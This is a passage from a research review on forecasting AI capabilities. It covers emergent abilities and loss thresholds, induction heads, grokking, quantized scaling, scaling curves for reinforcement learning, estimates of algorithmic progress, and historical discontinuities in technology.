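*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) provides the most direct evidence that scoring methods alone don't explain sudden abilities. Du, Zeng and colleagues trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion weights on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and tested them on 12 sets of questions throughout training. Models with the same loss performed about equally well, whatever their size. On eight of the sets, performance improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, which were exam questions and math word problems in the two languages, all the models performed at chance level until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to improve.

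Du and colleagues then replaced the strict score on the two sets of exam questions with continuous measures, including the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. The threshold was still there. One continuous measure, the Brier score, also improved before the threshold. It adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the truth, so lower scores are better, and a model can improve its score without any knowledge of the subject. With four options, a model that gives 100% to a random option scores 1.5 on average, while a model that gives 25% to every option scores 0.75.

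These thresholds are more like bends than jumps, because scores climb gradually once the loss falls below 2.2. Still, a researcher who had only models with losses above 2.2 would have had no trend in exam scores to extrapolate. The 2.2 figure is specific to one mix of text and one tokenizer, so it can't be applied to other models.

Some changes inside a network really are abrupt. One example is the formation of induction heads, small mechanisms that continue repeated patterns. If "Mrs Dursley" has appeared earlier in a text and "Mrs" appears again, an induction head finds the earlier "Mrs" and raises the probability of the word that followed it, "Dursley". This helps a model learn new associations from its input without changing its weights, which is called in-context learning.

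*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) reports that these mechanisms form during a short window early in training, when in-context learning also improves sharply. The window didn't coincide with any planned change in the training settings, and small models trained on different text went through the same transition. As expected from the mechanism, models got worse at predicting tokens that broke an earlier pattern, because they now predicted that the pattern would repeat.

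Researchers have since partly explained this suddenness. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, held chosen parts of a network's activity fixed throughout training and identified three smaller circuits that interact to form an induction head. If a mechanism needs several parts before it is useful, slow progress on each part may bring little benefit until the last one is in place. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, found that the timing of this abrupt change follows a rule in a simplified transformer trained on a minimal task. The time until an induction head forms grows with the square of the input's length, so doubling the length makes it take about four times as long.

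Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained networks on small datasets generated by a rule, such as arithmetic tables with some entries missing. In some runs, the network memorized the entries it had seen but still performed at chance on the missing ones. After much more training on the same data, it went from chance to perfect accuracy on the missing entries. This delayed improvement, called grokking, took longer on smaller datasets.

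In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) traced the delay to the overall size of the network's weights. A network with large weights can easily fit its training examples, but it handles new examples well only if its weights are in a narrower range. It may therefore memorize the data quickly and then drift slowly towards weights that also work on new examples. By adjusting the size of the weights, they produced grokking with images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on the arithmetic-like data where Power and colleagues had found it.

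Grokking shows that a network's ability can change suddenly without added data or weights. It is weaker evidence about large language models, because developers seldom train them long enough to memorize most of their training text. But Du and colleagues suggest that a model might fit some patterns, such as addition, long before it fits the text as a whole.

Induction heads and grokking also arise suddenly, but within a single training run. A user who sees only finished models won't notice a transition they all went through in their first few days of training. Most disputes about emergence are about differences between finished models of different sizes, where chance also matters. For *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), researchers trained many small models of each size on addition, changing only the random numbers that set the starting weights and the order of the examples.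 At many sizes, the models fell into two groups when tested on longer sums than they had trained on, one that did well and one that did badly. A researcher who trained one model of each size could therefore find a sudden jump or a smooth trend, depending on luck. Developers of the largest models can usually afford only one full run per size.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of networks, accepts that the choice of measure explains some reported cases of sudden abilities. But it also cites several studies that found sharp transitions in continuous measures. It leaves open which changes in behavior reflect a change in the network's mechanism.

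### How many small jumps make a smooth curve

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed an explanation of how abrupt gains in ability can add up to a smooth fall in average loss. They suppose that what a model learns comes in separate pieces, which they call quanta, such as a fact, a rule of grammar or a procedure for adding. A model has either learned a given quantum or it hasn't.

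Some quanta are useful much more often than others. Michaud and colleagues number them from the most to the least used and assume that the k-th is needed in a share of predictions proportional to 1/k^(α+1), where α is a positive constant. They also assume that models learn the quanta in this order, and that each one lowers the loss by the same amount on the predictions that need it. After a model has learned the first n, its reducible loss is proportional to the total frequency of all the others:

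sum over k > n of 1/k^(α+1) ≈ n^(−α)/α

This is a power law in n. If every quantum takes up the same number of weights, n is proportional to N, and the reducible loss falls as N^(−α), the same form as the term A/N^a in the scaling law. A similar argument applies to data. If a model needs the same number of examples to learn each quantum, it needs more text to learn the rare ones, and the loss falls as D^(−α/(α+1)).

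Michaud and colleagues built an artificial problem with 500 tasks in which this pattern should appear. In each task, a model had to determine whether a 100-digit binary string had an odd or even number of ones in a different set of three positions. They set α to 0.4, so the most common task appeared 25 times as often as the tenth most common and about 630 times as often as the hundredth. The loss on any single task stayed flat and then dropped, generally earlier for more common tasks. The average loss over all 500 tasks followed a smooth power law.

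The pattern is less clear in real language. Michaud and colleagues tested the Pythia models, a series of open language models of different sizes, on about 10 million tokens. The loss on some tokens dropped at one particular model size, as the theory implies for tokens that depend on a single quantum. On most tokens, it fell at several sizes. They suggest that predicting these tokens depends on several quanta, just as a person's height depends on many genes. That may be right, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because a mixture of enough quanta can produce almost any gradual curve. The predicted exponents don't always match the measured ones either. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds that the theory accounts well for the effect of model size but usually underestimates how quickly loss falls with more training steps.

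Even as a rough picture, the quantization model explains how errors on one task can fall much faster than the average loss. Forecasters can use a smooth loss curve to estimate roughly how many more quanta the next model will learn, but to predict which ones, they also need to know how often each quantum is useful in the training text. A benchmark that draws on hundreds of quanta will probably improve steadily, while one that depends on a single rare quantum may not improve for years. This may partly explain why broad averages of AI performance look smoother over time than results on individual tests.

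### How well researchers can predict test scores

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, checked how often scores on particular tasks follow a simple curve as the loss falls. They re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported reliable scaling. Only 18 (39%) improved smoothly and predictably. On the other 28, scores got worse with scale, rose and then fell, jumped abruptly, varied too much to fit a curve or showed no trend.

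Small decisions by the researchers could change the result. To compare models trained on different collections of text, researchers have to measure their loss on the same text. On a question-answering test called CoQA, which of two training collections looked better depended on whether Lourie and colleagues measured loss on web pages or on computer code. They also compared two studies that shared ten tasks. A test of common sense gave a clean trend in one study and an up-and-down curve in the other, which used fewer answer choices.

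These findings come from data that two earlier studies collected, and Lourie and colleagues say they may have missed biases that the two share. They also expect better methods could make such predictions more reliable. Some of the apparent disorder has a simple cause. In one study, a test of yes-or-no questions showed no trend because the models covered too narrow a range of losses, but a trend appeared in the other study, which covered a wider range.

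Later work is somewhat more encouraging. The review *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that loss corresponds closely to ability as long as the training data stay the same, even if developers change the model's size, design or tokenizer. This fits what Du and colleagues found, and it may explain why predictions fail in practice, since developers are always changing their data.

Researchers can also forecast performance without a simple formula. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network that predicts a model's future accuracy from its past accuracy and its losses on individual tokens. On 66 tasks, the network's predictions were off by 1.99% on average, compared with 3.56% for a standard S-shaped curve. An irregular trend may therefore be predictable, although predicting a model's accuracy on existing tests is easier than predicting which new abilities will appear.

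Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, estimated how high a score developers can get from a model given the compute used in its initial training, which is closer to what a buyer or regulator wants to know. Using about 7,000 models and intermediate versions from 2022 to 2026, they estimated a score boundary for each amount of compute that only a small share of models exceeded. They fitted the boundaries on earlier models and checked them on later ones. On four of six benchmarks, the share of later models within the boundary was within two percentage points of what they expected. In mathematics, the boundary kept rising for the same amount of initial training compute, so something else was responsible for part of the progress.

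### Reinforcement learning has curves of its own

Reinforcement learning is one likely source of those gains in mathematics. After a model has learned to predict text, the developer gives it problems whose answers a program can check. The model attempts each problem many times, and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. Developers use this method to produce reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

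Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours finding out whether this training is as predictable as ordinary training. The share of problems that a model solves can't rise above 100%, so they used an S-shaped curve instead of a power law:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

R₀ is the success rate at the start, C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, and A is the ceiling that the success rate approaches. M is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. If B is 1, for example, a model has made 75% of its possible gain at three times M and 90% at nine times M, so any further compute can add at most the remaining 10%.

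They fitted this curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run on a model with 8 billion weights and used it to predict the next 50,000 fairly closely. Most changes to the training method affected how fast the model approached its ceiling, but a few moved the ceiling. One small change, using more precise numbers in the network's last layer, raised it from 52% to 61% of the problems. This helped reduce a rounding mismatch, in which the program that generated the attempts and the program that adjusted the weights calculated slightly different probabilities.

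Khatri and colleagues also found that methods that look better in short runs can do worse in long ones because they have lower ceilings. A developer can estimate a stable method's ceiling from the early part of its curve, but that estimate doesn't carry over to other methods.

The S-shape may not always be right. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) fitted two curves to each of two training runs, one that levels off and one that rises by the same amount each time compute doubles. The curves were hard to tell apart over the range used for fitting, so the runs were continued to almost twice the compute. The model trained on mathematics kept following the rising curve more closely, while the model trained on mathematics and code began to level off. Separately, Khatri and colleagues tested their predictions mainly on held-out problems of the same kind as the training problems, and predictions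 for other subjects are less reliable.

Reinforcement learning doesn't replace the earlier training. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) reports that models with a lower loss after the earlier training also did better after reinforcement learning. The correlation between that loss and later performance was between −0.93 and −0.99, and it was strongest for the models given the most reinforcement learning.

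Compute for reinforcement learning has recently grown much faster than total training compute because it started from so little. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, used 100,000 GPU-hours for reinforcement learning, which Khatri and colleagues put at 3.75% of the compute for its initial training. OpenAI increased its reinforcement learning compute more than tenfold from o1 to its successor, o3. Starting from R1-Zero's level, a developer could multiply this compute by about 27 before it equalled the compute for initial training. After that, it can't keep growing much faster than the developer's total training compute.

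## How much algorithmic progress came from a few large innovations

Scaling laws describe how a model's performance changes with compute and data when the developer's methods stay fixed. But methods also improve, so a developer today can match an old model with far less compute than it originally took. If these reductions came from thousands of small refinements, they might continue as steadily as improvements in chip manufacturing, but if they came from two or three large ideas, past progress is little help in predicting when the next one will arrive.

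### Measuring an idea in units of compute

Researchers compare innovations by their compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which an innovation reduces the compute needed to reach a given performance. Gundlach and colleagues, whose work on algorithmic progress supplied a few figures for the last section, define it formally. Let L_old(C) be the loss that an old method reaches with compute C, and L_new(C) the loss that a new method reaches. The compute-equivalent gain f(C) is the number for which

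L_old(C) = L_new(C / f(C))

If f(C) is 4, the new method matches the old one with a quarter of the compute. An innovation is scale-invariant if f(C) is the same for every C, and scale-dependent if it varies. Sometimes f(C) doesn't exist. For example, if a new method stops improving at some loss, no amount of compute will let it match an old method that reaches a lower loss.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) gives the best-known estimate for language models as a whole. The researchers gathered test results on the same few collections of text for about 230 models from 2012 to 2023, using developers' results or running the tests themselves. They then fitted the scaling-law formula to these results, but counted a model with N weights published in year Y as if it had N · e^(g(Y − Y₀)) weights, where Y₀ is a reference year and g is a constant rate of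 improvement. They treated training data the same way, with a separate rate.

On this fit, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This kind of estimate implies a gain of about 22,000-fold from 2014 to 2023. (Later papers often quote the figure for 2012 to 2023.) Compute grew about a millionfold over the nine years from 2014, so better methods account for about 42% of the combined growth on a logarithmic scale.

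People usually draw the 22,000-fold gain as a smooth exponential because the formula behind it assumes a constant rate. When Ho and colleagues let the rate change once, at a date they chose, they found a pronounced difference only for the start of 2017, the year the transformer was introduced. They didn't have enough data to detect smaller changes. They also call the 22,000 figure a naive extrapolation, because no comparison in their data shows even a 10,000-fold gain.

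### The transformer and everything else

Before 2017, the leading language models were LSTMs (long short-term memory networks). An LSTM reads a text one token at a time, updating a running summary as it goes. A transformer can draw directly on any earlier token, and during training it processes all the tokens at once, which suits chips that do many calculations in parallel.

Ho and colleagues estimated that switching to the transformer gave a compute-equivalent gain of 7.2 (interval 3.3 to 45.7), which they describe as nearly two years of progress at the average rate. They also cite an earlier comparison on English-to-French translation, in which a transformer matched a 2014 model with 61 times less compute. Both gains are far smaller than the 22,000-fold gain to be explained.

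Gundlach and colleagues looked for the rest by experiment. They swapped one component at a time in a modern transformer with 3.6 million weights, usually for an older alternative, and measured how many times more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss. The largest gain, a factor of 1.87, came from rescaling the network's numbers before each layer's main calculation instead of after it. AdamW, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each weight, gave a factor of 1.67 over plain gradient descent. A newer way of encoding word order gave 1.44, and a newer function inside each unit gave 1.17. Different learning rate schedules changed the result by less than 5%.

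These gains don't multiply. Four changes made since 2017 should together have been worth 3.55, but a transformer with all four reversed needed only 1.33 times as much compute. From the LSTM to the modern transformer, multiplying the single gains predicts 21.7, and the measured gain was 7.9. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that the parts of a system are adapted to each other. A Model T engine would probably perform worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T, so anyone who tested it there would give the modern engine too much credit. (Their 1.33 and 7.9 come from fitted curves. Individual training runs give 2.7 and 5.9, which are still well below the products.)

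They then included published estimates for three things they hadn't tested. Mixture-of-experts designs, which use only some of a network's weights for each token, might be worth a factor of 2, better data a factor of 3, and better tokenizers a factor of 1.6. Multiplied together with the gains they had tested, these come to a factor of about 76, which is 290 times too small.

The missing factor could be a matter of scale. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes and fitted a power law to each family's reducible loss. The exponent was −0.067 for LSTMs and −0.093 for modern transformers. By these fits, halving the reducible loss takes about 1,700 times the compute with a transformer and about 31,000 times with an LSTM. (Both are far above the 90 implied by Hoffmann and colleagues' exponent, which came from other text and another tokenizer, so the contrast between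 the two designs is more informative than either number.)

When two methods follow power laws with different exponents, the gain itself grows as a power of compute. If the transformer has compute C, the LSTM needs more by a factor proportional to

C^(0.093/0.067 − 1) = C^0.39

Each tenfold increase in the transformer's compute therefore multiplies its advantage by about 2.4. The experiments show the start of this growth. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a total loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the advantage was about 77-fold at 2017 compute budgets.

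By contrast, the many refinements since 2017 save about the same fraction of compute at every scale tested, because a transformer built to an early recipe had a scaling exponent of −0.089, close to that of a modern one.

The second scale-dependent innovation corrected Kaplan and colleagues' advice about model size. Gundlach and colleagues calculate how much compute the old advice wasted, assuming that developers followed it. Their formula gives a factor of only 1.2 at 10²⁰ FLOP, because the old and new recommendations are nearly the same at that scale. It gives 3.7 at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model in 2023, and about 18 at 10²⁴. Nobody knows how many developers followed the old advice. Ho and colleagues calculate a smaller factor of 2 to 4 for the largest models of their time.

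Putting these together at 2023 compute, Gundlach and colleagues reconstruct a total gain of 3,360 over the LSTM:

| Innovation | Compute-equivalent gain | Share of the total, on a log scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352x | 72% |
| Rebalancing model size and data | 3.7x | 16% |
| Everything else they count | 2.6x | 12% |

"Everything else" includes the published estimate for mixture-of-experts designs but leaves out data and tokenizers, which the researchers considered too uncertain. The total still falls short of 22,000 by a factor of 6.5. Even so, two innovations make up 88% of it, so the gains it covers were far from evenly spread across many ideas.

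### Progress compared with what?

Gundlach and colleagues also conclude from the same curves that measured algorithmic progress depends on the baseline. If a developer trains a mixture-of-experts transformer every year with more compute and never changes the design, its compute-equivalent gain over an LSTM grows by about 63% a year. Its gain over an ordinary transformer, which uses all its weights for every token, stays at 2.

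Both calculations are correct. The LSTM falls further behind the transformer as training compute grows, so a gain measured against the LSTM increases even if nobody has a new idea. But much of that gain is compute saved relative to an LSTM trained with 10²² FLOP, which no developer would have built. A forecaster who extrapolates the gain may therefore predict rapid growth in efficiency that a developer already using transformers will never see.

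Because the compute of notable models has grown about fourfold a year, a single scale-dependent invention can produce a smooth exponential gain. A smooth curve of algorithmic progress therefore need not reflect a steady series of inventions. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) treats the importance of scale-dependent inventions as weak evidence against extrapolating past rates of algorithmic progress. Their importance also affects whether AI systems could speed up AI research without more compute, which a later section discusses.

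### How far to trust the reconstruction

The models in these scaling experiments had at most 29 million weights, and the compute of 2023 is roughly five orders of magnitude beyond them, so small errors in the exponents greatly change the extrapolated total. If the gap between the LSTM and transformer exponents were 25% smaller or larger, and the curves still agreed with the measurements at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total of 3,360 would become 485 or 35,860. If the fitted coefficients stayed fixed instead, the total would range from 17 to 2.16 million, but those curves would no longer match the measured losses. An earlier version of the paper, extrapolated to 10²³ FLOP, gave a total of more than 20,000, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). The ranking of the innovations is less sensitive to these changes than the total, since the two scale-dependent innovations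 account for most of the total in every test.

LSTMs might also have a steeper scaling curve with better settings, because researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers and hardly anyone has done the same for LSTMs. However, the experiments used passages of only 128 tokens, and transformers probably have a larger advantage on long passages.

Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on training data, and their account stops in 2023. These omissions matter more for judging how much progress came from large versus small innovations.

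### Better data as a source of many small gains

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, directly tested how much data contributed. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one openly published recipe for building and training a model and one public collection of text. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and the collections from OpenWebText (about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had recommended) to UltraFineWeb (a far larger collection that its makers filtered with a program trained to recognize useful text). Patel and Han then trained models from scratch on combinations of recipes and collections, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP.

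A model does best on text like its training text, so the researchers compared the results by average score on ten fairly easy benchmarks instead of by loss. Over the six years, better data gave a compute-equivalent gain of 12.0 and better recipes a gain of 3.7.

They describe the two gains as mostly independent, since adding a data effect to a recipe effect explains 88% of the variation in scores. But together, the 2025 recipe and 2025 data improved on the 2019 pair by a factor of only 1.57 a year, or about 15 in total, while multiplying the separate gains of 12.0 and 3.7 gives 44. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar shortfall when they combined innovations. Progress also wasn't steady from year to year. The Pile, a large 2020 collection, did worse than OpenWebText, probably because its patents, legal opinions and computer code were little help on English multiple-choice questions.

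This result is mostly compatible with that of Gundlach and colleagues. Patel and Han start in 2019, when every recipe was already a transformer, so they could not have found the largest item in the table. They also hold the method of choosing model size constant, which removes the second largest. For the smaller refinements that remain, both groups find a factor of less than 4 in models of this size. Gundlach and colleagues measured loss on one fixed kind of text, which captures little of the benefit of better data. Together, the experiments are consistent with one very large innovation in 2017, a serious mistake about model size that developers later corrected, and many modest gains from data.

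Data might matter less in the largest models. Patel and Han point out that a small model has little capacity to spare for poor text, while a large one can still learn from the useful parts. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so the developer has to repeat it in training. Most of the collections they tested are selections from the same archive of web pages, which limits how much further selection can improve them. They didn't test synthetic data, which models generate for training other models.

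The factor of 3.7 for recipes may also understate their importance. Patel and Han argue that the main benefit of many such changes was to make large training runs possible at all, because without them the adjustments to the weights can become so large that the run fails. A compute-equivalent gain measured in a small model reflects little or none of that benefit, because the small run would have succeeded anyway. It also reflects little or none of the benefit of the transformer's suitability for parallel chips, which lets a developer finish a large run sooner but doesn't change the number of operations.

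### Why estimates of the yearly rate differ so much

Anson Ho, who co-led the study that produced the 22,000 estimate, has since raised his estimate of the pace and become less confident about what it measures. In Epoch AI's 2026 review, his best guess is that the compute needed for a given capability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2- to 50-fold. This covers all training, including reinforcement learning and other steps after a model has learned to predict text. He also cites Parker Whitfill's criticism that the 2024 analysis assumes all developers have equally good methods at any one time. If the developers with the best methods also train the largest models, the analysis may not separate the two advantages, and the true growth rate might be as little as a ninth of the estimate.

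An even higher estimate comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which looks at how quickly the minimum compute needed to reach a given score has fallen. A weighted average over many scores gives a factor of about 60 a year, so the requirement halves about every two months. Such calculations often rely on only a few models. For example, Epoch AI notes that GPT-5 matched Grok 4 about a month later with a fifth of the compute. Taken literally, that is a 5¹²-fold reduction per year, or about 240 million-fold.

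*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the training time needed to reach GPT-2's loss fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5 times a year. That is a much larger gain than Gundlach and colleagues found for small models, and growing budgets can't explain the drop because performance is held fixed at GPT-2's level. However, the figure measures time rather than compute, so some of the drop may come from using chips more fully.

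| Estimate by | Period | Gain per year | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | 2019–2025 | 1.6x | Score on easy benchmarks, small models |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2012–2023 | 2.1x | Loss, extrapolated to 2023 compute |
| Cunningham and colleagues | 2019–2026 | 2.5x | GPT-2's loss, measured in training time |
| Ho and colleagues | 2012–2023 | 2.8x | Loss on standard texts |
| Epoch AI | Recent years | 10x | Capability, counting all training |
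| MIRI | Recent years | 60x | Capability that another model has already reached |

The high estimates are based on capabilities instead of loss, and developers can improve capabilities in ways that barely affect loss on ordinary text. One way is distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the abilities of the older model BERT with about 3% of its training compute. The 3% excludes the compute used to train BERT, so part of the apparent gain in efficiency comes from compute that had already been spent. Distillation lets developers catch up using much less compute, but it doesn't show that anyone could have reached the same level first with so little.

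Even allowing for this, Ho doubts that design changes could explain a tenfold efficiency gain every year. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier and has a recognizably similar design. He thinks better data and scale-dependent innovations are both important, but he isn't sure they explain all of the gain. He also notes that capabilities kept improving over the year before his review without much growth in training compute. Better data can explain that improvement, but scale-dependent innovations can't, because their gains grow only with compute.

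Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, makes the strongest claim for data. But he also sees signs that algorithms have begun to matter more again, including a new optimizer called Muon, changes to the transformer by DeepSeek and Google, and above all the success of reinforcement learning.

### Reasoning models

Reasoning models are the most plausible candidate for a large innovation since 2023. OpenAI released the first one, o1, in 2024. It used little more training compute than GPT-4o, the model it was probably based on, but did far better on science and mathematics questions.

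Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated the size of this gain in Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025). They fitted an S-shaped curve to the benchmark scores of earlier OpenAI models against their initial training compute. They used the curve to estimate how much compute an ordinary model would need to match o1, then divided that by GPT-4o's compute. On a test of graduate-level science questions, the ratio was about 9. Across three science and mathematics tests, and in a similar comparison of two Claude models from Anthropic, it was generally around 10, although individual estimates ranged from about 1 to 100. Ho and Berg think this gain is plausibly larger than the one from the transformer, at least on these tests. They were presumably comparing it with the estimate of 7.2, not with 77 or 352.

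Part of the gain comes from using more computation for each answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produces 10 to 20 times as many tokens when it reasons at length as when it doesn't. Because Anthropic let users switch off the longer reasoning, Ho and Berg could separate its effect from that of the additional training. They found that each contributed a factor of roughly 3.

The reasoning model saves money overall only if people ask few enough questions. By Hoffmann and colleagues' rule, a model with ten times the training compute would have about three times as many weights and cost about three times as much per token to run. The reasoning model avoids the tenfold training bill, but because it uses 10 to 20 times as many tokens, each answer costs roughly three to six times as much as the larger model's.

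The gain from reasoning also varies by subject. About 10% of the benchmarks that Ho and Berg examined showed essentially no improvement, and reasoning helped little with writing fiction or guessing where a photograph was taken. It helped most in mathematics, where a program can check the answer. Their estimates are rough because they had few models to compare and had to guess which ordinary model each reasoning model came from.

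On Epoch AI's index of general capability, the best models gained about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards, according to *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*. The speedup roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models, but its estimated start is some months before o1's release, so reasoning models may not be the only cause.

Reasoning models could count as a breakthrough in this report's sense, because a large gain came from a new kind of training rather than a larger training run. But the method depended on earlier scaling. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen successful attempts if the model sometimes succeeds. Millidge observes that ordinary language models had become good enough for this by the time the method began to work, and he partly credits better data. Ho thinks the same training would probably have been a waste of time on a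 model as small as GPT-2. If so, reasoning is another scale-dependent innovation, and a researcher who tried it in 2019 might reasonably have concluded that it was a bad idea.

A compute-equivalent gain is also an awkward measure of an innovation like this, because the equivalent amount of compute means little for a task that no ordinary model can do at any feasible size. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* includes reinforcement learning and the ability to handle images and sound among the changes that nobody can really express as efficiency.

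### Algorithms elsewhere in computing

Algorithms in the rest of computer science often improve in large, infrequent steps. *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (Sherry and Thompson, 2021) traces the history of 113 families of algorithms, using 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers. The algorithms in each family give exact solutions to the same problem, such as sorting a list or finding the shortest route through a network. After the first algorithm in a family, researchers found an average of only 1.44 improvements. About half the families improved little or not at all, while 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year on average. Sherry and Thompson contrast these "large, but infrequent improvements" with the smooth progress of hardware.

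One example is arranging items in a search tree so that lookups are as fast as possible on average. With the obvious method, the number of steps grows exponentially with the number of items, n. In 1971 Donald Knuth published a method that takes about n² steps, and in the same year two other researchers reduced this to about n · log n. Nobody has since found an exact method whose number of steps grows more slowly.

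These gains depend on scale, much as the transformer's do. Replacing a method that takes n steps with one that takes log₂ n makes the work 2 times faster for 4 items, 4 times faster for 16 and about 50,000 times faster for a million. With the same discoveries, the median algorithm family improved by 6% a year on problems with a thousand items and by 28% a year on problems with a billion.

But Sherry and Thompson's method exaggerates the contrast with hardware. They count an algorithm as an improvement only if it lowers the rate at which the worst-case number of steps grows with the size of the problem. This excludes algorithms that merely halve the work, and so leaves out small gains that might smooth the curve. Training a neural network is also not an exact problem with a provably best answer.

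Linear programming, the mathematics of allocating limited resources, is a useful check because researchers have timed the actual software, so their measurements include small improvements. Ho and colleagues cite one comparison in which better algorithms made the software more than 1,000 times faster between 1988 and 1995, and another in which they made it only 9 times faster between about 2001 and 2020. The two comparisons used different programs and test problems, but speed grew by a factor of about 2.7 a year in the first period and only about 1.1 a year in the second.

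## How often AI capabilities have jumped ahead of trend

AI capabilities can improve steadily even when algorithms improve in large, infrequent steps, because developers combine many methods and often need years to get the best out of a new one. To tell whether capabilities have jumped ahead of trend, researchers need a series of past results and a rule for extrapolating them.

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the project kept extending until 2020, measures a jump in years:

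size = (new record − old record) / previous yearly rate − years since the old record

If a record has been rising by 2 units a year and then rises by 200 units after a five-year wait, it has made 100 years of progress in five, so the new record came 95 years early. If the quantity grows exponentially, the same calculation applies to its logarithm. AI Impacts calls a discontinuity large if it is more than 100 years ahead of trend, and robust if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new result plainly falls outside it.

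### A century ahead of schedule

AI Impacts gathered likely examples of discontinuities from its own searches and from the public, chose measures that had data, and ended up with 38 trends in 21 areas of technology. Ten events produced a large and robust discontinuity in at least one trend.

| Event | Measure | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | More than 1,000 |
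| Steamship *Great Eastern*, 1850s | Size of ships | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude of man-made objects | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a military load across the Atlantic | 351 |
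| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of bridge spans | More than 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | About 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a military load across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Highest temperature of a superconductor | 140 |

Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, traces some of the jumps to steady progress that the measure had ignored. Planes got faster every year after 1903, but their speed couldn't affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until they could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. By then they were roughly four times as fast as the best ocean liner. Missiles are a clearer case. A missile is unpowered for most of its flight, so it has to start out very fast to go far, and any missile that could cross the ocean was bound to break the speed record by a wide margin. Grace points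 out that somebody who had followed rocket speeds could have forecast this jump. Similarly, if an AI system's accuracy per step rose steadily until it could suddenly finish long tasks, somebody who had followed that accuracy could have forecast the change.

Nuclear weapons and the superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇ depended on new physics. Over a thousand years, chemical explosives had improved from about half the strength of TNT to twice its strength. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as strong as TNT. Physicists had thought their theory ruled out superconductors above about 30 kelvin, but YBa₂Cu₃O₇ remained superconducting above 90 kelvin.

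Other jumps happened because someone had an unusual goal. The Paris Gun fired shells 25 miles into the air, when the previous record was about one mile, but it was inaccurate and wore out its barrels. Grace suspects that engineers could have built such a gun earlier but had no reason to. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but it never filled its holds.

The size of a discontinuity can depend heavily on how the earlier trend is extrapolated. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years early if ships were growing exponentially. But the warships that AI Impacts used for comparison had been growing faster than exponentially, along a hyperbola, and on that curve the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early.

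Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, had a large and robust discontinuity. The researchers deliberately chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so this share is not a reliable estimate of the probability that AI will have one. AI Impacts calls it a loose upper bound. AI Impacts also made a more useful comparison, between features of a product, such as the size of a ship, and measures of performance close to the product's purpose, such as how much cotton one worker can clean in a day. The 16 product features had an average of 4.6 discontinuities each, counting every jump of more than ten years' progress. The six performance measures averaged 0.3 each, and none of those was large. Six trends is a small sample, but the difference makes sense because people who work on a product usually put most of their effort into its main purpose.

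Neither of the two AI trends in the study jumped more than ten years ahead. The rating of the best chess program rose so evenly from 1984 to 2018 that a point four years ahead of the trend stood out to Grace. AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that persuaded many researchers to take up neural networks, was a few years ahead of a trend only two years long.

Ten years is a very demanding threshold for AI, though. If a measure doubles every seven months, a system would have to beat the previous record about 145,000-fold to be ten years early. Such jumps are therefore absent partly because the field normally moves so fast. Being one year early can still matter a great deal to competitors and governments.

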